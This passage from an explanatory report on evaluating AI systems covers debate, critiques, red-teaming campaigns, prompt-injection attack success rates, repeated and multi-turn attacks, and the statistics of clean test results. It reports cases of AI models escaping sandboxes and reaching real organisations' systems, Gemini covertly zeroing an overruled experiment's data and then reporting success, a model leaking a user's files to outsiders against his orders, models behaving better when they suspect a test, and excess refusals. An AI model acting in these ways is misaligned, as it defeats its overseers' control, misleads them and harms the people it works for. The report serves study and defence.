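Supporters of debate reply that better debaters should also be better at exposing lies. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found support for this by training models to debate themselves. In his talk, Michael added that debate was the only arrangement they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. He warned that the results did not carry over cleanly to other tasks.

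A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw in an argument so long that its opponent can't find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that small errors in the supporting claims don't overturn the conclusion.

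Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain a newer version with an example. Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her, and lists 66 that she says do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Each time her opponent, Bob, checks a random paper from her list, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. Ten checks would catch her about 95% of the time.

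If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false one could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check them all. Under the new rules, he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

The saving is larger when every claim rests on further claims. With three levels like the one above, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false claim in each debate, so about 190 debates would catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking everything would require examining 99³ (about 970,000) claims.

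This proof concerns idealised debaters and assumes that the judge decides the smallest claims correctly. It also excludes many sound arguments. A mathematical proof, for example, can fail because of one wrong step, so an honest debater who relies on such a proof may have no acceptable way to present it. Trained models may also depart from the theory. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports experiments with the 2025 design in which the models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in their opponent or conveyed no information. Li and colleagues expect their own rules to be easier to train with, because under them honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

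A third problem is that a judge may make the same kind of mistake every time. Voudouris and colleagues (2026), whose work Carro and colleagues discuss, argue that dishonest debaters could exploit such mistakes and that a varied panel of judges might reduce the danger. Carro and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven that mixed models, but not on panels of seven copies of one model. The judges on the mixed panels also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds, so the gain may not have come from the variety of models. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

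### When a debate is worth its cost

A single critique is usually a better choice than a debate for checking ordinary outputs. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge did just as well after reading only the solution and the critic's first message. The judge's verdicts with and without the later rounds agreed 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting the solver reply to the critic, except when they weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length.

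The extra rounds also take time to read. A debate like those in Carro's study is about 600 words long, so a person reading 240 words a minute would need almost 42 hours to read 1,000 of them, and a panel of three would need 125 hours in total. One person could read 1,000 critiques of 100 words each in about 7 hours.

Before paying for either, an organisation can test whether its critic judges outputs more accurately than its judge does. It can have the two separately classify 100 outputs that experts have already marked as right or wrong. If the judge gets 65 right and the critic 80, the critic could help. If both get about 70, a debate between equally good models is unlikely to help. The organisation should then check whether the judge tests the critic's claims or just repeats them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the study by Elasky and colleagues, reports that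 stronger models were more likely to test the claims.

A reply to the critic is most likely to help when the judge can't check the objections, for example when a manager has to rule on a technical dispute. The reply may expose a false objection, but it may also lead the judge to dismiss a true one, so the organisation needs to count both effects. Suppose a judge who reads only critiques accepts 12 of 30 drafts with seeded errors and rejects 60 of 570 sound drafts. With replies, the judge accepts 15 of the drafts with errors but rejects only 20 of the sound ones. The replies save 40 sound drafts and let through 3 more errors, so even before counting the extra reading time, they are worthwhile only if one missed error does less harm than about 13 wrongly rejected drafts. A clinic whose missed errors include wrong doses would probably do better without replies.

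## Probing a system for failures by red teaming

Critics, panels and debates judge existing outputs, while a red team searches for failures that ordinary use hasn't produced yet. The number it finds depends heavily on its search method, so the same model can seem nearly safe in one campaign and highly vulnerable in another.

### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose the clinic wants its AI assistant to read patients' messages and attachments, look up records, change bookings and send routine answers by itself, instead of only drafting replies. Before allowing this, the clinic could run a red-teaming campaign in seven steps.

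1. Define the failure. The assistant fails if it sends one patient's information to anyone without a right to it, or changes a booking without the patient's request. A clumsy reply doesn't count.
2. Choose realistic conditions. The testers use a sealed copy of the clinic's software with invented patients, and give the assistant the same tools, permissions and instructions it will have in real use.
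3. Run fixed tests. A list of known attacks and awkward requests, written in advance, gives a first failure rate that the clinic can measure again after every change.
4. Probe adaptively. For a set number of hours, the testers choose each new attempt in the light of how the assistant responded to earlier ones.
5. Confirm each finding. Someone who didn't run the test checks in the logs that the information really went out, then repeats the test to see how often it happens.
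6. Group the findings by cause. Thirty leaks may all come from one fault, such as the assistant treating text in an attachment as an order from staff.
7. Fix the causes and test again.

The basic measure is the elicitation rate, the share of attempts in which a given test procedure produces a failure. When the attempts are attacks, security researchers call it the attack success rate.

### Fixed tests and adaptive probing

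Fixed tests can miss most of what a determined attacker would find. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an exercise from January 2025, when CAISI, a centre within NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute. The exercise concerned agent hijacking, also called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out.

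The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task but came across a planted instruction to do something harmful. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using randomly selected tasks from one simulated workplace. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside.

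Setting tasks aside matters because an attack tuned on a few tasks might work only on those. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target's surroundings.

The model dates from 2024, so the 81% figure doesn't show how newer models perform. But developers can only prepare a system for attacks they know about, and attackers keep inventing new ones. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so one success is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

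Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. An organisation choosing fixed tests should therefore prefer attacks that have beaten resistant models, because withstanding attacks collected from weaker ones proves much less.

The tests also need checking, because a bug that prevents an attack from working can make an agent look safe. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, which included fixing bugs in its standard scenarios.

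An average over many tests can also hide the failures that matter most. CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely by task. Stealing files succeeded relatively rarely, but a single success would do far more damage than many stray emails. The clinic should likewise report leaked records and wrongly changed bookings separately.

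### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. When CAISI tried each of those five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual figure was 80%, which suggests that on some tasks most or all of the attempts failed.

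Repeating tests can reveal more new failures in one system than in another, even if both fail 20 of 100 tests when testers try each test once. The difference depends on how the failures are spread across the tests.

| System | Failure rate, one attempt per test | Tests failed at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A: 20 tests always fail, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| B: every test fails one time in five | 20% | 89% |

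Red teamers can't distinguish System A from System B by trying everything once. System A has 20 definite weaknesses that its developers can look for and fix, while System B has a small weakness everywhere, which a patient attacker can exploit almost at will.

Developers have begun to publish results by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on how it tested the model, covers adaptive attacks in coding, computer use and web browsing. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A clinic therefore could not use the coding result alone to judge an assistant that operates its booking screen.

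Newer models do much better on a single attempt. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Anthropic's later model Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 0.43% for computer use. In web browsing without safeguards, the rate was 0.68% (1 in 148), compared with 80.4% for Opus 4.6.

Even a 0.43% failure rate on a single attempt could matter if an attacker can keep trying. If every scenario had that same chance of failing on each attempt, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in 58% of scenarios. If the failures all came from a few weak scenarios, more attempts would hardly raise the share that fail. Buyers can't tell which is true from the single-attempt rate, so they also need results for many attempts.

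### Longer conversations

Many safety tests send one prompt and judge one reply, but real users have longer conversations. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models both ways. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also made 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Their employer, Cisco, sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses.

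| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look about equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns.

All three of Amazon's Nova models failed less often in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts, and Nova Lite's failure rate was 34.7 percentage points lower. Which model looked safest depended on the test. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models, at 7.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate on single prompts.

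Length may not explain the whole difference in the Nova results, because the two tests also used different kinds of attack. The single prompts followed set templates, whereas the longer attacks used strategies such as role-play. A model could be weak against a few of the templates and fairly good at resisting a persistent user. Conley and Chang present the figures as a comparison and don't claim to know the causes.

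The share of conversations with a failure would rise somewhat with length even if earlier turns didn't make a model more likely to fail, because each reply is another chance to fail. A model with an independent 2.2% chance of failing on each reply would fail at least once in 10.5% of five-reply conversations.

The multi-turn attacks also came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Attacks within one conversation may succeed or fail together, so small differences between models mean little. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. Turning on reasoning for the model Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Because settings can matter this much, a clinic should test the exact configuration it plans to use.

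Anthropic made a similar case for longer tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026. As Business Standard describes it, one model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time. Each question may look harmless while the whole conversation reveals a plan to defraud a vulnerable person. The conversation counts as a failure if even one reply is inappropriate.

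Counting a conversation as failed if any reply is bad suits failures where one bad reply does the harm, but it produces much higher rates than counting individual replies. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being bad, about 18% of ten-reply conversations will fail. One report could therefore give a failure rate of 2% and another 18% for the same system.

Progress can also differ between single-prompt tests and longer conversations, so a single overall score can hide changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave a slightly lower share of harmless responses to single prompts than its predecessor. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

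### Realistic conditions

Red teams often make a test more tempting than ordinary work, because a rare failure might otherwise never appear. This is another reason the failure rates they find are a poor guide to how often a system fails in daily use.

Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rates are probably much lower in office work, where most tasks can be done within the rules.

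Mythos 5 also shows why a red-teaming campaign has to define the failure it is looking for before it starts. Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on the security company Gray Swan's prompt injection test. But a model can be very good at ignoring an attacker's instructions and still break its own user's rules to finish a job.

Small changes in the instructions can also affect the results. In November 2026, Anthropic published a related test called Siren, which used routine tasks where forbidden resources would have helped. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to get around them. If the clinic's testers spell out rules that its staff won't, the assistant will look safer than it is.

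A harder problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Help Net Security notes that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and external testing.

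Realistic tests can also do real damage if the AI can reach systems outside the sandbox. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reread the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The evidence was in the transcripts, but Anthropic found it only when it searched them for this kind of failure. The clinic should check that its test copy is cut off from live records, and keep the logs so that it can search them again.

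### Automated probing

A person can read and steer only so many conversations, so developers now use AI models for much of the probing. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* to look for serious misconduct by AI agents.

The researchers first think of a situation in which a failure would do harm and write it up as a simulated workplace. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, then supplies an AI auditor that runs the simulation over many turns with the target model. The researchers read the transcripts by hand and adjust the scenario until they find a convincing failure. They then stop changing the scenario and run it 20 times on each model. Another model, GPT-5.5, classifies each transcript, for example as "covert sabotage" or "compliant".

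In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. Gemini objected to an experiment that would change a model's training, but the project leader overruled it. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues present, Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so the run finished normally but did nothing. Gemini then reported success and admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

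Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, although many openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. Gemini's covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 34% to 74%. More importantly, the researchers had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version might have drawn covert sabotage from a model that showed none here.

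It is also unclear whether Gemini believed the situation was real. In 12 of the 20 runs, it mentioned that it might be in a test, more than any other model did. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether suspicion made sabotage more likely.

### Checking what the search flags

Automated probing produces far more transcripts than people can read, so a program or model usually flags the suspected failures. Many of those flags are wrong. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used an automated search to look for hijacking failures in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Between 70% and 90% of the findings were false alarms.

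A finding counted as confirmed only if the agent had read a planted instruction, had taken a dangerous action immediately afterwards, and had succeeded. This check could change which method looked better. One version of the search produced 18 findings, none of which were confirmed as attacks, while another produced only 13 findings but one confirmed attack.

Language models used as judges make other mistakes. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's November paper lists several weaknesses, including overlooking harmful information, preferring longer answers and favouring models from the same company. A judge may also pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

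The second check therefore also has to include a sample of the transcripts that nobody flagged, as in an audit of any automatic grader.

Luck also affects how much a search finds. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of their search with five random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. The runs produced from 0 to 16 findings, and neither version was consistently better. An organisation comparing two search methods should run each several times, because a single run can easily favour the wrong one.

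### More failures or more kinds of failure

A long list of confirmed failures may contain only a few different problems. When Bhatt and colleagues increased the number of search agents to 100, the number of attacks found rose from 10 to 54, but the number of kinds of attack stopped rising at four once there were 20 agents.

The study covers one small model with 12 tools, so 20 agents won't be the right number elsewhere. Its count of 54 may also be too high, since another part of the paper reports only 13 verified attacks across several other experiments. But the distinction is still useful for planning. More examples help a team measure how often a known weakness appears or check a fix, but to find new weaknesses, the team probably has to search differently.

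Another of their comparisons supports this. A single improved search agent found five attacks, all of one kind, while a group of three simpler agents with different strategies found only two attacks, but of different kinds. The numbers are tiny, but they agree with the result from having different reviewers read the same papers, where variety also turned up things that repetition missed.

The team can also use the groups to decide what to fix. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach protected data, and bypassing the limits of a web-fetching tool.

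These categories describe what the model did, but not necessarily why. If the model treats any block as an obstacle to its task, the last two could share a cause, and one change to its training might fix both. The first might need a different fix, such as tighter limits on which servers the model can reach. A team can test whether two categories share a cause by fixing one and seeing whether the other shrinks.

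### Comparing success rates

People often use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rates often can't support such claims. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison that is meaningless even if both figures are correct.

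They set two conditions for a sound comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate things worth comparing. The campaigns need the same definition of success, the same range of harmful goals and comparable conditions for the attacker, including the number of attempts. The second, measurement validity, is that each campaign measures its rate accurately.

Many comparisons fail the first condition because they score one method on a single attempt and another on the best of several. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for one attempt barely changed except at the highest settings, but the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied, so the model became less like system A in the earlier table and more like system B. Two campaigns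 that allow different numbers of attempts can therefore produce very different success rates for the same model.

An inaccurate judge breaks the second condition. Suppose a system fails in 5% of attempts, and two judges each recognise 90% of the failures. The first wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses, so the measured failure rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.5%. The second wrongly flags 10%, which raises the measured rate to 14%. A campaign that used the second judge would make the same system look more than twice as dangerous as one that used the first.

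Such rates can differ widely between tests, even when the same company runs both. In Anthropic's two sandbox tests, Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 39% of scenarios in one and, according to Exame, 25.8% in the other. The rates for Mythos 5.1 were 21% and 12.7%. Mythos 5 misbehaved roughly twice as often as Mythos 5.1 in both tests, so comparing the two models within each test is more informative than either rate alone.

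Comparisons over time have the same problem. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites Anthropic's system card from June 2026, reports 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for the newest model, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable than Opus 4.6, or Anthropic may have used stronger attacks in June. Only the two June figures can be compared, and only if the attacks suit both models equally well.

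Testing every system with identical attacks can be unfair, because attacks developed on one system may work best against that system. An organisation choosing between two assistants can instead give equally skilled testers the same number of hours with each, and have one judge score both without knowing which is which. The result is still specific to those testers and those hours, but it shows which assistant held up better against the same effort.

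### Fixing and retesting

After a fix, the clinic should first repeat the exact tests that failed. Passing them shows only that the assistant now handles those cases, so the testers also need to try new examples with the same cause and then do another round of adaptive probing. CAISI saw the jump from 11% to 81% in a model that was already much more resistant to known attacks than its previous version.

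The clinic also has to check for the opposite failure. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 for help that would hide a suspicious payment from investors. In some runs the model helped him, but in another it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors, even after he told it to stop. Training a model to resist dishonest users could reduce the first failure and increase the second, so a retest needs to count both.

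Fixes can also make a system refuse too much. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks added little protection.

Suppose the clinic's assistant failed 24 of 200 fixed tests before the fix and fails 2 afterwards. The first team had confirmed 30 failures with five causes in 40 hours of adaptive probing. After the fix, a new team confirms 9 failures with two causes in the same time, including one cause the first team never found. The new team's results show that the assistant isn't ready to send messages by itself, even though the fixed tests suggest that the problem has almost gone. The assistant also now refuses 14 of 200 ordinary requests, up from 4. If the clinic handles 100 ordinary requests a day, its staff will have to answer about five more of them by hand.

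## How many clean tests support a claim of safety

Suppose the clinic fixes both remaining causes, tests the assistant again and finds no failures. How much the result proves depends on the number of tests, how likely they were to expose a fault, and how closely they resembled real use.

### The basic bound

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is

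(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean run of 300 would therefore be surprising if the failure rate were 1% or higher, and statisticians say that it rules out such rates with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit very close to

95% upper limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n

| Clean tests | Upper limit | Failures a day at a million uses | Failures at the clinic's 100 requests a day |
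|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 | up to one a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 | up to one in 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 | up to one in 100 days |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the tests can't show that it is zero, however many there are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of how often language models fail at easy maths problems, gives a range of 0 to 0.00053% for models with no failures in a test of a million. (The upper end is above 3 in a million because it matches a stricter standard than 95% confidence.)

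A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 tests with one failure support only "below 1.6%".

Clean tests are also weak evidence that a long run of future outputs will be clean. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after 300 clean tests the probability that the next 300 will all be clean is 301/601, or about half.

### How far a clean result should change our minds

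Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should reduce our suspicion of a system. She compares two possibilities: the system has an elevated failure rate p, or it has an acceptable rate of half that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first possibility divided by its probability under the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

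Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. If p is 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds and 458 to divide them by ten. After 458 clean prompts, someone who began at 50% would put the probability of elevated risk at about 9%.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 0.1%, clean results on all 520 give a ratio of 0.77, which lowers a probability of 50% only to 44%.

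Turning the formula round gives the number of tests needed for a chosen ratio:

n ≈ 2 × ln(1 ÷ ratio) ÷ p

For a tenfold cut at 1%, this gives 2 × 2.3 ÷ 0.01 = 460, close to the exact 458. Kaur derives the target ratio from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start even, the tests have to cut the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

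A clinic that required zero failures in 458 prompts would reject a system with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% about 90% of the time. Running more tests and counting the failures is a better way to tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

Kaur also claims that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because a system with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence that the risk is acceptable.

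### When a clean campaign is worth more

Adversarial challenge can make a clean result much more informative. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure produces a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of one clean result is then

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would expose 90% of unsafe systems but also fail 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. With ordinary prompts that have a failure rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results.

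| Procedure | Finds a failure in an unsafe system | Finds a failure in an acceptable system | Clean result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 ordinary prompts, rates of 0.1% and 0.05% | 41% | 23% | 0.77 |
| Campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Campaign that breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 0.67 |

The two campaigns are equally good at breaking unsafe systems, but a clean result from the second is only slightly stronger evidence of safety than one from the ordinary prompts. The second campaign might give testers an administrator's password at the start, or count every clumsy reply as a failure. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a clean result convincing.

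The rates of 90% and 10% are illustrative, and anyone who relies on such figures has to measure them. The clinic could ask a developer for 20 versions of the assistant with known faults and 20 that it considers acceptable, and have testers attack all 40 without knowing which are which. If the testers get failures from 18 of the faulty versions and 2 of the acceptable ones, the measured rates are 90% and 10%, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 68% to 99% and from 1% to 32%. If the true rates were 68% and 32%, a clean campaign would only roughly halve the odds that the assistant is faulty.

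Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, as with seeded errors in a review. And nobody can be certain that the "acceptable" versions are acceptable, so Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when testers can't estimate it.

A campaign counts as one trial, even if the tester makes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. A second trial needs a different tester who starts from scratch. Two clean campaigns would then cut the odds 81-fold, but only if the testers don't share blind spots.

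### When the tests don't match the arithmetic

The 3/n bound requires independent tests, but many test sets are variations on a few templates. Suppose the clinic's 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten versions each. If the correlation between results from the same template is ρ, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. With a correlation of 1, they count as only 30. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for a formal report.

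The tests must also resemble real use. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) estimates reliability from inputs sampled in proportion to how often they occur. If a fifth of the clinic's messages are about medication but none of its 300 clean tests were, the assistant could still fail on every medication question, which would be 20% of all messages.

The number of faults a team has fixed is no substitute for such a sample. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

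Replaying real conversations is one way to get realistic inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They had a new model write the next reply in conversations from earlier OpenAI models, and used its failure rates to predict its failure rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

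The forecasts could still be badly wrong. In one kind of failure, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real use, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. A 3/n limit accounts only for chance in sampling, so it would not reveal such an error. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially.

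A scorer that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it detects a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). With a detection rate of 40%, 300 clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2.5%.

Williams and colleagues allowed for missed failures when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Finding none supported an upper limit of 0.00286% on the rate of each kind. The simple formula would have given 0.00043%, nearly seven times lower. At a million uses a day, the more cautious limit allows about 29 failures of each kind per day.

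### When the model recognises a test

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones.

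A model that can recognise a test may not use that ability. In two groups of tests for misconduct, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, far less often than the copies recognised the tests when asked.

In the worst case, though, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and only the unrecognised tests provide any evidence. Suppose the model passes 30,000 tests but recognised 99% of them. The other 300 support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, not below 1 in 10,000. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind would lower that limit slowly, so the clinic would do better to replay realistic messages.

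Test recognition can also distort the measurement of q₁. If the versions with known faults misbehave even when they recognise a test, but the real assistant hides its fault, the campaign will look better at exposing faults than it is.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to appear reliably in any practical number of ordinary tests. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million test conversations.

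In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from tests that show no failures. A query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and measure it by sampling many answers or, for a specific harmful answer, by reading the probability directly from the model.

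The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest about one in 100.
3. Fit a straight line through these points and extend it to rarer queries.

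Suppose the line passes through a probability of 0.06% for one query in 100 and 1.1% for one in 1,000. The scores are about −2 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5. Extending the line gives 6.6% for one query in 10,000 and 19% for one in 100,000. A developer expecting 100,000 queries should therefore prepare for at least one that produces the failure about a fifth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and assumed that both contained the same mix of queries,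 which isn't true when an attacker adapts to the model.

Extrapolation fails when the test set lacks the kind of input that is riskiest in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict the attacks.

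The forecast can also fail because the highest scores follow a curve instead of a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, in one of the larger errors by a factor of about 60. They also retrained small models so that their worst failures became easier to forecast, but they have not tried this on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

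If testers know which inputs are risky, they can test those more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 1% of the clinic's messages have attachments, and the assistant fails on 2% of these and on nothing else. An ordinary sample of 3,000 messages would include about 30 with attachments and probably no failures. A sample of the same size with 1,500 such messages would produce about 30 failures, and multiplying the 2% failure rate by the 1% share gives the overall rate of 0.02%. But this helps only with risks the testers have thought of. If all 3,000 tests were clean, the 1,500 messages without attachments would still support only the claim that the failure rate on such messages is below 0.2%.

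### Setting a stopping rule

The team should decide before testing when it will stop, because stopping as soon as the results look good can make almost any system pass. Suppose the clinic restarts its count after every failure without changing the system, and stops when it has 300 clean tests in a row. A system with a 1% failure rate would reach that point after about 1,900 tests on average. The clinic would then claim "below 1%" despite having seen many failures.

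A written plan can still allow for some bad luck. For example:

- Run 370 tests. If all are clean, stop and claim a failure rate below 1%.
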